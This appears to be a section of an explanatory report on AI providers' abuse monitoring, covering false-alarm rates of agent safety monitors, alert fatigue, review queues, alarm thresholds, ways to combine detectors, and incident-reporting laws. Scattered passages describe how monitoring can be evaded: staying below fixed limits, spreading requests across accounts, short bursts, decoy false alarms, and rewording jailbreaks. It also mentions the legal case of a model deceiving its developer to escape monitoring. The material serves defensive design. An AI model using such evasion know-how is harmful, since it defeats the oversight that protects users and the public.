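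He also expected operators to learn to ignore alarms when precision was low, even if there were few enough alarms to investigate them all. No experiments on intrusion detection existed at the time, so he relied on research from settings such as power stations and paper mills. This research suggested that most operators stop trusting a device well before half of its alarms are false.

To reach 50% precision with one real event a week, the provider in the example could have only one false alarm a week, a rate of 0.0003% per test. Running fewer tests would also reduce false alarms. Testing each slice once a day at the original 0.1% rate would produce 14 false alarms a week and a precision of about 7%, but the provider might then wait most of a day for an alarm.

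### Measured rates for safety monitors

Yan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing*, measured how often monitors wrongly report an agent's behaviour as unsafe. They ran published monitors on trajectories from three sets of test cases. A trajectory is a record of everything an agent did during a task. In their main experiment, 239 of 510 alarms were false. The last two rows of the table come from a second, larger experiment.

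| Test set | Monitor | Alarms | False | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATBench | Granite Guardian | 76 | 44 | 57.9% |
| ATBench | AgentDoG 1.5, 2B | 56 | 30 | 53.6% |
| TraceSafe | AgentDoG, 4B | 269 | 122 | 45.4% |
| TraceSafe | StepGuard | 109 | 43 | 39.4% |
| Agent-SafetyBench | Granite Guardian | 1,627 | 425 | 26.1% |
| Agent-SafetyBench | AgentDoG, 4B | 2,427 | 213 | 8.8% |

Each of these alarms concerns a single trajectory, so it corresponds to a flag in the running example rather than to an alarm about traffic. Yan and colleagues kept the alarms' labels sealed until their rankings were final, but they don't explain who judged each trajectory safe or unsafe, or how.

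The share of alarms that are wrong also depends heavily on the test set. The larger AgentDoG model was wrong in 45.4% of its alarms on one set and 8.8% on another, probably in part because the sets contain different proportions of unsafe behaviour. Live traffic contains far less unsafe behaviour than any of the test sets. If a monitor has a precision of 60% on a set that is half unsafe, its precision would fall to about 0.15% on live traffic where one trajectory in a thousand is unsafe.

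Yan and colleagues then tried to rank the alarms by how likely they were to be false. Their method, positive-unlabelled learning, needs examples of only one class. Here these were 40 trajectories per setting that the monitor had passed and that were known to be safe. The difficulty is that these differ from the false alarms, which are the safe trajectories the monitor rejected. The method deals with this in four steps:

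1. A classifier learns to distinguish the safe examples from the alarms. The method then shifts the safe examples towards the boundary between the two groups, so that they look more like something the monitor would reject.
2. A model learns to score safe examples above alarms, with a reduced penalty for alarms that look as if they could be false.
3. Three such models, trained from different random starting points, rank the alarms. A single new model learns from their median ranking.
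4. A final adjustment moves alarms up or down according to their similarity to groups of safe examples and to each other.

Of the 27 alarms the method ranked most likely to be false, an average of 22.7 were false. The best of the older positive-unlabelled methods found 17, and a small language model that reread each trajectory found 18. Ranking alarms by the monitors' own scores found 12, slightly fewer than the 12.7 expected from picking at random. Raising the alarm threshold on those scores would therefore have discarded real alarms at about the same rate as false ones.

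In the larger experiment, the top 5% of the ranking held the roughly 200 alarms judged most likely to be false. Of these, 94 were false, compared with 66 for the best older method. More than half were therefore genuine, which is a good reason not to use the ranking to dismiss alarms automatically. Yan and colleagues intend it to set the order of review, and a team looking for real events should start at the bottom of the list.

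No major provider appears to publish the false alarm rate of its traffic-level alarms. The figures they do publish are for single conversations, such as the 1% false positive rate at which Zhang and colleagues tested self-assessment. The researchers chose that rate as a setting, and it does not measure how many investigations were unnecessary.

Outside reports give examples of false alarms but not how often they occur. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" made Claude Fable 5's safety filters switch the user to a less capable model. The same question got a normal answer soon afterwards. Anthropic has said it is working to reduce such mistakes.

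### Alert fatigue in security teams

Alert fatigue is the tendency to respond slowly, or not at all, after many false or unimportant alarms. In published work, the closest parallel to a provider's reviewers is the security operations centre, a team that watches an organisation's computers for attacks.

In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed 115 million rule-based alerts generated between 2018 and 2022 on the network of an American supercomputing centre. The centre's nine-member security team received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. Even on the quietest days, if all nine had spent eight hours reading alerts, they would have had about 11 seconds for each. The team didn't read every alert, and from 2020 a router handled some automatically by blocking the addresses involved.

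Only 0.01% of the alerts were connected with successful attacks. At least 27% came from failed attacks, and 49% were "benign triggers", where the rule had correctly matched something that had a legitimate explanation. Despite the volume of alerts, four of the 11 successful attacks in the period couldn't be detected from them. The figures come from one unusually open research network and exclude alerts from individual computers.

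The 0.01% is also a share of alerts, not investigations. One attack on a database set off about 1,100 alerts, 1,069 of them for the same kind of login attempt. A provider that groups related alerts before review will have far fewer cases to read, but grouping doesn't necessarily improve precision, because false alarms also cluster.

For *99% False Positives* (2022), Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 security practitioners and interviewed 21. In the survey, 14 agreed that their tools frequently produce false positives and two disagreed. Despite its title, the study collected opinions and didn't measure a false positive rate. It was partly a response to an earlier interview study by Kokulu and colleagues, in which analysts didn't regard false positives as a significant problem. Alahmadi and colleagues found that practitioners attribute most false positives to benign triggers, which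 they don't count as tool errors.

A school assignment on phishing can also cause a false alarm. The detector correctly flags a rise in phishing-related requests, but there is no safety event, and the reviewer's time is wasted. Raising the threshold is a poor remedy because the rise may be large enough to exceed the new threshold too. It works better to record what the customer does, so that the next reviewer can close the case in a minute.

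The evidence that fatigue causes missed attacks is mostly anecdotal. Alahmadi and colleagues describe the 2013 theft of customers' card data from the retailer Target. New detection software found the attackers' malware, and a team in Bangalore passed the alarm to headquarters in Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that staff may have distrusted the software, but this is a guess about one case. Yang, Iyer and Wang (2024) cite a Forrester survey of 2,303 security staff in which 51% felt that the volume of alerts overwhelmed their team.

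Reviewers also make mistakes on the alarms they do read. In a 2026 field study, *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, 12 employees of a security centre judged alarms from their own workplace. They were right 83% of the time but could rarely give a correct justification. If the provider's reviewers were right 83% of the time on both real and false alarms, they would pass on 57 of the 336 false alarms each week and dismiss about one real event in six.

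### Alert fatigue in hospitals

Hospital studies have better measurements, because cameras and monitors record both the alarm and the response. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, stored every alarm from 77 intensive care beds for 31 days. They recorded 2,558,760 alarms. The audible ones averaged 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes. Four nurse scientists checked 12,671 irregular-heartbeat alarms against patients' records and other signals, such as blood pressure, and judged 88.8% of them false.

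That average covers large differences between types of alarm. According to *An algorithm strategy for precise patient monitoring in a connected healthcare enterprise*, the share of correct alarms in the same data ranged from 3.3% for one kind of slow heartbeat to 68.7% for ventricular fibrillation, which is often fatal. A provider should likewise record the precision of each type of alarm separately, since false alarms of one type may otherwise lead reviewers to distrust more reliable types.

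In *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, Bonafide, Lin and colleagues filmed 36 nurses in a children's hospital for 210 hours. For nurses outside the patient's room, they measured how response time to a potentially critical alarm varied with the number of that patient's alarms that had needed no action in the previous two hours.

| Earlier alarms that needed no action | Median response, intensive care | Median response, ordinary ward |
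|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 minutes | 9.8 minutes |
| 30–79 | 6.3 minutes | 11.6 minutes |
| 80 or more | 16.0 minutes | 8.3 minutes |

The trend in intensive care is striking, although the last figure is based on only 27 alarms. The ward medians show no such trend, but the slowest tenth of responses there took more than 25 minutes in the first group and more than 64 in the last. The sample was too small to adjust for workload, and nurses may have been slow because patients with many alarms need more care. Some nurses may also have behaved differently because they knew about the cameras.

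The same hospital repeated the study on a larger scale. AHRQ PSNet's *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms* (2017) reports that under 1% of alarms required action and that the average response took over 10 minutes. HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms* reports that nurses responded to alarms about lethal heart rhythms in 1.2 minutes, compared with 10.4 minutes for other alarms. Responses also slowed by 15% with each hour of a shift.

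These results apply only partly to language model providers. A nurse hears an alarm while caring for another patient, whereas a reviewer works through a written queue that software can sort, and a language model can read each case first without getting tired. But nearly every alarm is unimportant in both jobs, and the slower responses in intensive care suggest that people adapt to this within hours. There appears to be no comparable study of reviewers at a language model provider.

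Briefly delaying alarms, as hospitals could, may also be a simple way to reduce false ones. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* found that 87% of 565,413 alarms in a Kenyan neonatal unit lasted 30 seconds or less, so a short delay would have silenced most of them. The provider could similarly wait until a slice exceeds its limit in two consecutive hours. If the hours were independent, this would reduce false alarms from 336 a week to 0.3. But real counts are autocorrelated, and if one false alarm in ten persists into the next hour, about 34 a week remain and precision is 3%.

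### Review as a queue

Whether a team can keep up depends on its utilisation, the share of its working time that alarms take up:

utilisation = alarms per day × minutes per alarm ÷ minutes of review time per day

Assume that a review takes 30 minutes on average and that one reviewer is always on duty, in shifts. The team can then handle 48 alarms a day, exactly the number in the example. This sounds sufficient, but alarms arrive irregularly, and time lost while the queue is empty can't be recovered when several arrive at once. If alarms arrive at random and review times vary widely (the standard model assumes an exponential distribution), the average wait before a review starts is:

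wait = minutes per alarm × utilisation ÷ (1 − utilisation)

| Alarms per day | Utilisation | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 50% | 30 minutes |
| 36 | 75% | 1.5 hours |
| 42 | 88% | 3.5 hours |
| 45 | 94% | 7.5 hours |
| 47 | 98% | 23.5 hours |
| 48 | 100% | Grows without limit |

A second reviewer on duty would cut the average wait at 48 alarms a day to 10 minutes. With only one reviewer, the queue grows by 12 a day at 60 alarms a day. After a week, a new alarm has 84 others ahead of it, or 42 hours of work.

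Sorting the queue helps when the team is busy but not overloaded. At 45 alarms a day, if reviewers always take the most urgent tenth first, those alarms wait about half an hour on average instead of 7.5 hours, while the rest wait 8.3 hours. Sorting helps only if the real event ranks in the top tenth. Attackers can also exploit a queue. Axelsson mentions old advice to burglars to attempt a break-in during a building's normal operation, when guards are used to false alarms. Someone planning misuse could likewise use spare accounts to trigger false alarms with harmless bursts of traffic first.

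People review alarms and only a sample of flags because there are too many flags to read them all. At two minutes each, the example's 10,770 daily flags would take 359 hours to review, which would require about 60 reviewers each reading for six hours a day.

### Choosing a threshold by cost

According to *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, acting on every signal is expensive because most are false, while ignoring all of them makes the detector useless. A provider can look for the best point between these extremes by estimating what false alarms and missed events each cost.

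Assume that each of the 2,000 slices averages 4 flags an hour, and that one event a week raises the count in a single slice to an average of 12 an hour for six hours. All counts follow a Poisson distribution. A false alarm costs $50, which is half an hour of a reviewer's time. A missed event costs $20,000, and each hour before an alarm costs $500. The total weekly cost is:

false alarms × $50 + share missed × $20,000 + share caught × hours of delay × $500

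The last column replaces the $20,000 with $2 million.

| Alarm limit (flags per hour) | False alarms per week | Events caught | Average delay | Weekly cost | Weekly cost at $2 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 308 | 99% | 1.8 hours | $16,500 | $35,600 |
| 13 | 92 | 96% | 2.1 hours | $6,400 | $78,700 |
| 14 | 26 | 90% | 2.5 hours | $4,400 | $203,000 |
| 15 | 7 | 79% | 2.8 hours | $5,700 | $425,000 |
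| 17 | 0.4 | 47% | 3.2 hours | $11,300 | $1,054,000 |

With the original costs, the best limit is 14, which gives a total of about $4,400 (26 × $50 + 10% × $20,000 + 90% × 2.5 × $500). Precision is still only about 3%, so even a well-chosen threshold can leave reviewers with mostly false alarms.

The provider should compare neighbouring thresholds rather than ask whether its alarms are worth reading on average. Lowering the threshold from 13 to 12 adds about $10,800 in false alarms each week and saves only about $540 in missed events. Yet the alarms at 12 are worth reading on average, because a correct alarm saves enough to pay for about 400 reviews and there are only about 310 alarms for each real event.

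The harm from a missed event is the hardest figure to estimate, because the worst events may never have happened. Overdispersion would raise the number of false alarms at every limit.

### When a missed event would be catastrophic

If a missed event costs $2 million, the best limit falls from 14 to 12, and the provider should accept 308 false alarms a week. This is the argument for tolerating very low precision when the harm could be a biological weapon or an attack on a power grid. Similar reasoning underlies Anthropic's strict filters for Claude Fable 5, which, according to Understanding AI, has the same hacking abilities as Claude Mythos, a model the company had considered too dangerous for general release. But a blocking filter's mistakes fall on users, who can rephrase the question or accept a weaker model, while false alarms about traffic take time from the reviewers who are supposed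 to find the real event.

With one reviewer on duty, 308 false alarms a week lead to an average wait of over five hours. The event in the example lasts six hours, and the alarm comes almost two hours after it starts, so nearly half of the events the detector catches would be over before anyone opened the case. A second reviewer would reduce the wait to about 8 minutes for an extra $16,800 a week. That is far less than a $2 million loss, so a long queue is a reason to hire another reviewer before raising the threshold.

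Hiring more reviewers doesn't remove fatigue, though, because they still see about 300 false alarms for every real one. The limit of 12 would no longer be cheaper than 13 if the extra false alarms led reviewers to wrongly dismiss just 2 or 3 more real events in every hundred. The hospital results make an effect of that size plausible, but nobody seems to have measured it for this kind of work.

The provider can avoid much of the conflict by using the low limit only where the harm could be catastrophic. If 50 of the 2,000 slices concern biological weapons or attacks on infrastructure, a limit of 12 for those slices produces about 8 false alarms a week. A separate team could investigate each one thoroughly. Its members would know that every alarm was of the most serious kind, like the heart-rhythm alarms that nurses responded to in just over a minute.

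## Combining anomaly alarms with rule-based alerts

Reviewers who investigate anomaly alarms usually receive rule-based alerts too. Anomaly detection covers more than rules, which cover only what their writers anticipated, but it is wrong more often. How a provider combines the two determines how many events it catches and how many alarms reviewers have to read.

### The rules in use

The most precise rules look for a known item. OpenAI compares every image and video that users upload to its consumer services with hashes of known child sexual abuse material. Altering a single pixel completely changes an exact hash, so matching systems often use perceptual hashes, which stay similar when someone resizes or compresses an image. For uncatalogued images, OpenAI also runs classifiers from Thorn, a child-safety organisation.

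A canary token does the same job for text. The provider plants a string of 16 random letters and digits in a system prompt. There are about 8 × 10²⁴ possible strings, so the same one practically never appears elsewhere by chance. But a leak that paraphrases the prompt doesn't contain the token, so it sets off no alert.

Keyword and pattern lists, which OpenAI calls blocklists, match specific wording or formats, such as a sentence from a published jailbreak or the format of a card number. Users can evade them by translating the text or deliberately misspelling words. Short keywords also match harmless text, such as "bomb" in a recipe for bath bombs.

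Other rules trigger when the number of high-risk requests reaches a limit. For example, when an organisation's requests to GPT-5 repeatedly reach a high risk threshold, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. If such requests continue past a stated period, usually seven days, OpenAI ends the organisation's access to the model. An attacker can evade a fixed limit by staying just below it, and a warning email gives a careful attacker a rough idea of where the limit is.

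A rate limit caps the number of requests regardless of what they contain. With a limit of 60 requests an hour, someone with a stolen key can make at most 1,440 requests a day, even if every classifier misses them. Spreading the work over 50 accounts raises the cap to 72,000.

Rules have three advantages over statistical tests. A hash match triggers an alert on the first occurrence, whereas a CUSUM on daily counts may take most of a week. The reason for the alert is obvious to the reviewer, and the provider can state it to the customer. An auditor can also rerun the rule on the same data a year later and get the same answer, whereas an anomaly alarm is reproducible only if the provider also stored the baseline it used that day.

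### Four ways to combine detectors

Suppose two detectors look for the same kind of event. Each raises a false alarm on 2% of ordinary days and detects 80% of events, and their errors are independent. The simplest combinations are to act when either raises an alarm, or only when both do:

either: false alarms = 1 − 0.98 × 0.98 = 3.96%; detection = 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 96%

both: false alarms = 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04%; detection = 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%

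Raising an alarm when either the anomaly detector or the rule-based alert fires produces a false alarm about every 25 ordinary days. Requiring both to fire reduces this to about one every seven years, but misses more than a third of events. The right choice depends on how much harm a missed event could do. For help with biological weapons, it is better to raise an alarm when either fires, even though most of the alarms will be false.

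Requiring both detectors to fire before raising an alert also makes sense only if they can detect the same events. A hash rule for abuse images will never fire on a burst of phishing, so a provider that waited for both this rule and a phishing detector to fire would catch neither harm. Rules and anomaly detectors mostly detect different events, so by default a provider should alert when either fires, and require both only when they detect the same harm.

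A detector that uses little compute can also trigger one that uses more, as with the small and large classifiers. If the second detector has to confirm the alarm, the rule is the same as "both", but the provider can make the first detector very sensitive. Assume the first raises an alarm on 20% of ordinary days and 98% of days with an event, and the second keeps its false alarm rate of 2% and detection rate of 80%. Together they have a false alarm rate of 0.4% and detect 78% of events, and the second detector runs on about one day in five.

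The fourth option is a model that weighs all the scores. If the detectors give yes-or-no results, the model can multiply the odds of an event by a factor for each result, as with the signals in a single conversation. In this example, the factor is 40 for an alarm (80% ÷ 2%) and about 0.2 for no alarm. If an event is under way on one day in 100, its probability is 94% after two alarms, 8% after one, and 0.04% after none.

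The model does better if it uses the scores themselves, not just whether each one passed its limit, because two scores just below their limits can together be strong evidence. If both scores are normally distributed and an event raises both by the same amount, setting one limit on their sum detects 77% of events at a false alarm rate of 0.04%, compared with 64% when both scores must pass their own limits. At a false alarm rate of 3.96%, it detects 99%, compared with 96% when either score passing its limit is enough.

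The weights are hard to estimate because this requires labelled events, and a provider may have only a few dozen. The weighted score is also harder to explain to a customer than a rule. A sensible compromise is to let exact matches raise an alert on their own and use the weighted score for everything else.

### Correlated errors

The figures of 0.04% and 96% depend on independence, which is rare in practice. If both detectors have the same rate p, and r is the correlation between their alarms, the chance that both raise one is:

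p² + r × p × (1 − p)

The formula applies to false alarms with p = 2% and to detection with p = 80%. The table assumes that the correlation is the same for both and that an event occurs on one day in 100.

| Combination | Correlation | False alarms | Detection | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | – | 2% | 80% | 29% |
| Either | 0 | 3.96% | 96% | 20% |
| Either | 0.2 | 3.57% | 93% | 21% |
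| Either | 0.5 | 2.98% | 88% | 23% |
| Both | 0 | 0.04% | 64% | 94% |
| Both | 0.2 | 0.43% | 67% | 61% |
| Both | 0.5 | 1.02% | 72% | 42% |

Even a mild correlation of 0.2 between the detectors makes joint false alarms more than ten times as frequent as they would be if the detectors were independent. Correlation does less harm when an alert requires only one of the two to fire, but at 0.5 this rule misses 12% of events instead of 4%. Under both rules, a second detector that is perfectly correlated with the first adds nothing.

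A rule that alerts at 2,500 phishing flags a day and a CUSUM alarm on the same flags would be strongly correlated. Both become more likely to fire if an update makes the classifier stricter, and both miss a jailbreak that gets past the classifier. Detectors are closer to independent when they use different evidence, for example when one counts flags and the other counts user reports, though a news story about fraud can increase both counts.

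A provider can check whether the detectors are correlated by counting their joint false alarms on past ordinary days. Over a year, independent detectors would produce 0.15 joint false alarms on average, and detectors with a correlation of 0.2 would produce 1.6. Two in a year are good evidence against independence, since independent detectors would produce that many in only about one year in 100, but a year without any is only weak evidence for independence.

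### Requiring a short and a long window

Site reliability engineers, who keep large online services running, often combine two measurements of the same rate. Google's *Alerting on SLOs* explains the method for failed requests. A service level objective (SLO) is a target such as "99.9% of requests succeed over 30 days". The 0.1% of requests that may fail is the error budget, and the burn rate is how fast the service uses it up. At a burn rate of 1, the budget runs out exactly at the end of the 30 days.

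An alert requires the burn rate to exceed the limit in both a long and a short window. Google recommends these starting values:

| Long window | Short window | Burn rate | Budget used in the long window | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 5 minutes | 14.4 | 2% | Page |
| 6 hours | 30 minutes | 6 | 5% | Page |
| 1 day | 2 hours | 3 | 10% | Ticket |
| 3 days | 6 hours | 1 | 10% | Ticket |

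A page calls an engineer immediately, while a ticket can wait until the next working day. The long window ensures that the problem is large enough to matter, and the short window ensures that it is still going on. In every row, the short window is a twelfth as long as the long one.

A provider can apply this to flags by replacing the budget with the baseline. The 2,000 daily phishing flags in the running example are about 83 an hour. Suppose the alarm is on while the rate is at least 50% above this, or about 125 an hour, over both the past hour and the past five minutes. At 14:00 a new jailbreak triples the rate to 250 an hour, and at 15:30 the provider blocks it. The alarm starts at about 14:15, when the hourly count reaches 125. With only the one-hour window, it would last until 16:15. Adding the five-minute window ends it about four minutes after the fix, so staff can quickly tell whether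 the fix worked.

The second window covers the last five minutes, which are part of the last hour, so it doesn't provide independent confirmation. It mainly shortens alarms and does much less to reduce the number caused by chance.

Google advises against simply waiting until the rate has stayed above a limit for some time before raising an alert. If the rule requires an hour above the limit, a total outage takes as long to trigger an alert as a barely noticeable fault, and by then the outage has used 140% of the month's error budget. Each dip below the limit also restarts the wait. In Google's example, a rule that requires ten minutes above the limit never triggers an alert for total outages that last five minutes and recur every ten. An attacker who worked in short bursts could escape a safety alarm in the same way.

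Percentage limits don't work for small slices. In Google's example, one failure in a service with ten requests an hour produces a burn rate of 1,000. A single flag would also far exceed the five-minute baseline of a company with 3 flags a day. Google suggests combining small services, using longer windows or generating artificial traffic. Combining services can hide the complete failure of one, just as the platform total hid the homework company's burst.

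Google also notes that alerts can come too late. With a target of 99.999%, a total outage uses up the month's error budget in 26 seconds, before anyone could respond. Releasing a change to 1% of users first extends this to 43 minutes. An alarm also comes too late for a harm so serious that one output is too many, so the provider has to rely on blocking filters and gradual releases.

### Grouping duplicate alarms into one case

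Several alarms often go off for the same event. In Google's example, a fault that uses 10% of the error budget in five minutes also exceeds the one-hour and six-hour limits, so it would send three notifications unless the system suppresses two.

Running separate tests on slices of traffic makes this problem worse. Suppose Tuesday's burst of 2,600 phishing flags triggers alarms for the total, one country, one topic, one model version and 12 accounts, plus the rule-based alert, which is set at 2,500. Handling these 17 notifications separately at 30 minutes each would take 8.5 hours. If the system groups them into one case, a reviewer can start with the accounts and see immediately that they use the same prompt.

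Deciding which alarms belong together is difficult. Grouping them by a likely common cause, such as linked accounts, similar prompts or the same release, works better than grouping them by shared flagged conversations. The platform total contains every flagged conversation, so grouping by shared conversations would put a stolen key in one account and a jailbreak in another into the same case.

New alarms should join an open case without paging anyone again, unless they raise its severity or come from accounts that weren't affected before. The provider should close a case after a set quiet period, perhaps a day, because otherwise alarms from the next event could join the old case and go unnoticed. If 17 alarms all come from the same 600 extra flags, they are no stronger evidence than the flags themselves. A user report or a canary token in the same case adds more evidence.

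### What the providers publish

Microsoft's abuse monitoring for Azure OpenAI, among the most fully documented systems, combines several of these methods. It uses content classifiers and a separate component that scores each customer's pattern of use. According to Microsoft, this score reflects how often harmful content appears, how severe it is, whether the behaviour seems intentional, and whether it is increasing. The score is a weighted combination whose inputs include rules of thumb. An AI model can then review the flagged activity and trigger a more expensive review by an employee.

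If Microsoft confirms that abuse has passed a threshold, it emails the customer, who can usually explain or fix the problem. Severe or repeated abuse may lead to suspension or termination. Microsoft's *Limited access* restricts the exemption from human review to customers with a Microsoft account team or in an eligible programme, and some advanced models have stricter criteria.

In a Microsoft Q&A thread (2026), a startup founder described requests to Azure OpenAI failing with an error message about unusual behaviour, and refused to pay for a support request to find out why. After asking the product team, a Microsoft moderator explained that the abuse detection system had blocked the account temporarily and on purpose. One case can't establish how common such blocks are, but it shows that customers need a free and quick way to appeal automatic restrictions.

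In ChatGPT, OpenAI typically warns the user or blocks the answer, and bans accounts only in very limited circumstances, according to *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*. For developers who send safety identifiers, OpenAI can block a single end user from its models after a high-confidence violation. It currently uses these blocks for risky biological or chemical activity. Developers can also have safety alerts sent to their own systems, so that they can investigate before their whole organisation loses access, according to OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution*.

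OpenAI has used anomalies to identify which new rules it needs. In its documentation for GPT-4, it wrote that it investigated anomalies in API traffic to learn about new types of abuse and improve its policies and enforcement.

Anthropic's *Preventing and monitoring model misuse* describes automated actions and reviews that start when customers' violations meet "rules and thresholds that we continually refine". People review edge cases and regularly audit the classifiers. Under Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the customer is responsible for human review.

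Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"* says that Google may log a customer's prompts to check for a violation if automated classifiers detect suspicious activity that needs investigation. Logging only after detection protects other customers' privacy, but if a slow scheme only becomes suspicious in its third week, investigators may not have the prompts from the first two. Google's *Abuse monitoring* describes a similar order for the Gemini API, with automated scanning first and then manual detection if a project is consistently suspicious.

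These descriptions give the order of the steps but hardly any of the quantities. They omit the thresholds, the signal weights, the share of alarms that are false, and the time between an alarm and a decision. They also don't specify whether the companies use formal tests such as a CUSUM or a simple comparison with last week. Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because attackers could use a published threshold to work out how much they can do unnoticed. Error rates and response times would help attackers much less, and outsiders need them to judge whether the monitoring works.

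### From an alarm to a response

The first decision is how urgent the case is. OpenAI assesses its most serious cases with what OpenAI calls "structured criteria", without publishing them. A provider could start with three levels, such as these made-up ones:

| Severity | Example | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Low | One account's phishing flags rise from 3 to 15 a day | A ticket for the next working day |
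| Medium | One prompt produces phishing emails in hundreds of accounts | A reviewer starts within an hour |
| High | A conversation appears to contain real help with a biological weapon | An immediate call to specialists and lawyers |

An alert's severity should depend on the possible harm and how fast it is growing, and much less on how improbable the count is. A school assignment may push a count ten standard deviations above the baseline, while the most dangerous case may be a single conversation.

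The reviewer then rules out technical causes, such as a classifier update or a logging fault, and reads some of the flagged conversations. The reviewer should find the slice where the rise is concentrated before reading, so that more of the sampled conversations are relevant. Only 600 of Tuesday's 2,600 phishing flags belong to the rise, so ten random ones would include two or three that do. In the homework company's account, 57 of 60 flags belong to the rise, so nine or ten out of ten would be relevant.

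If one account is the cause, the provider can restrict that account in steps while keeping the rest of the service available. It can hold back answers while extra checks run, lower the rate limit, remove a feature, block one end user or suspend the customer. For example, before Anthropic launched Claude's computer use tool, it prepared a way to disable the tool for accounts that showed signs of misuse.

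If many accounts use the same jailbreak, the provider has to change a filter. The Anthropic safeguards report of May 2025 says that adjusting a classifier can often take one to ten days, while an attack that reveals a fundamental weakness may take weeks or months to fix. A blocklist entry for the jailbreak's wording can block it for part of that time, until users reword the prompt. Before switching the entry on, the provider should run it on stored harmless conversations. If it matches none of a million, its true false positive rate is probably below 3 in a million, or about three wrongly blocked conversations a day for a service that handles a million a day.

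If the rise began with a release and affects every account on the new version, the best response may be to restore the old model or system prompt. This works quickly, but the provider must have kept the old version ready to run. It also affects everyone on the new version, so it is much less disruptive when only 1% of users have it.

### Which steps can be automatic

An automatic action is worthwhile if the harm it prevents when the alarm is right outweighs the harm it causes when the alarm is wrong. If S is the saving from a correct action and W is the cost of a wrong one, the precision has to be higher than:

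W ÷ (W + S)

If slowing down an account until a reviewer is free costs $100 when the alarm is wrong and saves $500 when it is right, the action is justified at any precision above 17%, so even a single detector with 29% precision is enough. Suspending a business customer for a day might cost $20,000 if it is a mistake and save $5,000 otherwise. That requires a precision above 80%, which the two detectors in the example reach only if both must raise an alarm and their errors are almost independent.

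Actions that are quick, narrow and easy to undo are good candidates for automation. Examples are blocking one answer, delaying a stream, lowering a rate limit and opening a case. People should decide on lasting suspensions, full rollbacks and reports to the police, because mistakes there do serious damage and a few minutes of reading can prevent many of them.

OpenAI's handling of suspected child abuse images follows this division. When a classifier flags a possible case, OpenAI temporarily removes the image and a human moderator reviews it. OpenAI permanently removes the image and reports it to NCMEC only if the moderator judges it illegal. Its blocks on individual end users are harder to justify. OpenAI says it can't currently unblock an identifier, which is a good reason to have a person confirm each block first, but its description doesn't make clear whether a person does so.

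An automatic temporary limit on the account also helps when reviewers are busy, because it prevents most of the harm while an alarm waits, say, five hours in a queue. The limit should expire by itself if nobody reviews the case. Otherwise, an overloaded team will leave innocent customers restricted indefinitely.

### The rule written afterwards

Once reviewers understand an event, they can often write a rule for it, so that the next occurrence triggers an alert immediately instead of after a statistical test. For the phishing jailbreak, the rule could match its fixed phrases and count the accounts that use it. The provider should test the rule on conversations from the event that the rule's author didn't use, because a rule can easily match only the examples its author has just read.

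Rules accumulate, and because any one of them can raise an alert, their false alarms add up. If each of 200 independent rules has a false alarm on 0.1% of days, there will be at least one false alarm on about 18% of days. Each rule should therefore have an owner, a record of the event that prompted it and a review date. The provider can delete rules that haven't produced a correct alert in a year, except where the harm would be catastrophic. Useless rules add to alert fatigue, which makes reviewers dismiss correct alerts.

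A new rule also changes the anomaly detector's data. If the rule blocks phishing requests before the classifier reads them, the number of phishing flags falls, and the provider needs a new baseline. The provider should keep counting blocked requests, because a sudden drop in that count may mean that users have found a version of the jailbreak that the rule doesn't match.

### Reporting deadlines

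The law limits how long a provider can take to report the most serious events. California's SB 53, as published by Counsel Stack, requires developers of frontier models (roughly, the most capable ones) to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York's RAISE Act is stricter. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and its deadlines appear in the Senate's *A. 9449*.

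| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Start of the period | The developer discovers the incident | The developer determines that an incident occurred, or learns enough for a reasonable belief |
| Imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority |

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents without undue delay, but sets no fixed number of days.

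Very few safety events in a provider's traffic would fall under the American laws. New York's definition covers theft of or tampering with a model's weights that results in death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk means death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes a similar definition in California. Tuesday's phishing burst would not qualify, and neither would a conversation in which the model gave real help towards a weapon that nobody built.

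California's statute counts the 15-day reporting deadline from discovery of the incident. An analysis by the California State Assembly instead describes it as 15 days from the incident, which would make a slow detector a legal problem in itself. California and New York limit how long a provider can take to report an incident once it knows about it, but not how long it can take to detect one. This creates a slight incentive to look less closely, although New York's penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation are small compared with the harm involved.

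It is less clear when the 72 hours start if an alarm sits unread. A provider could argue that it hasn't learned any facts until someone opens the case, but relying on this would be unwise, especially if an automated reviewer has already written a summary. If the 72 hours start with the alarm, a team with a 42-hour backlog, like the one that receives 60 alarms a day and can handle 48, has only 30 hours left to investigate and report. It would already have missed the 24-hour deadline for an imminent danger. High-severity alarms therefore need to bypass the backlog and go directly to someone who is on call, day or night, and has the authority to make the report.

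## How detectors are tested, and what past incidents show

Before relying on a detector, a provider needs to know what share of safety events the detector catches, how long it takes to catch them, and how many false alarms it raises. Real events are too rare for the provider to measure detection rate and speed quickly, but tests with replayed traffic and artificial bursts can partly make up for this. A trial on live traffic gives the most realistic count of false alarms.

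### Replaying past traffic

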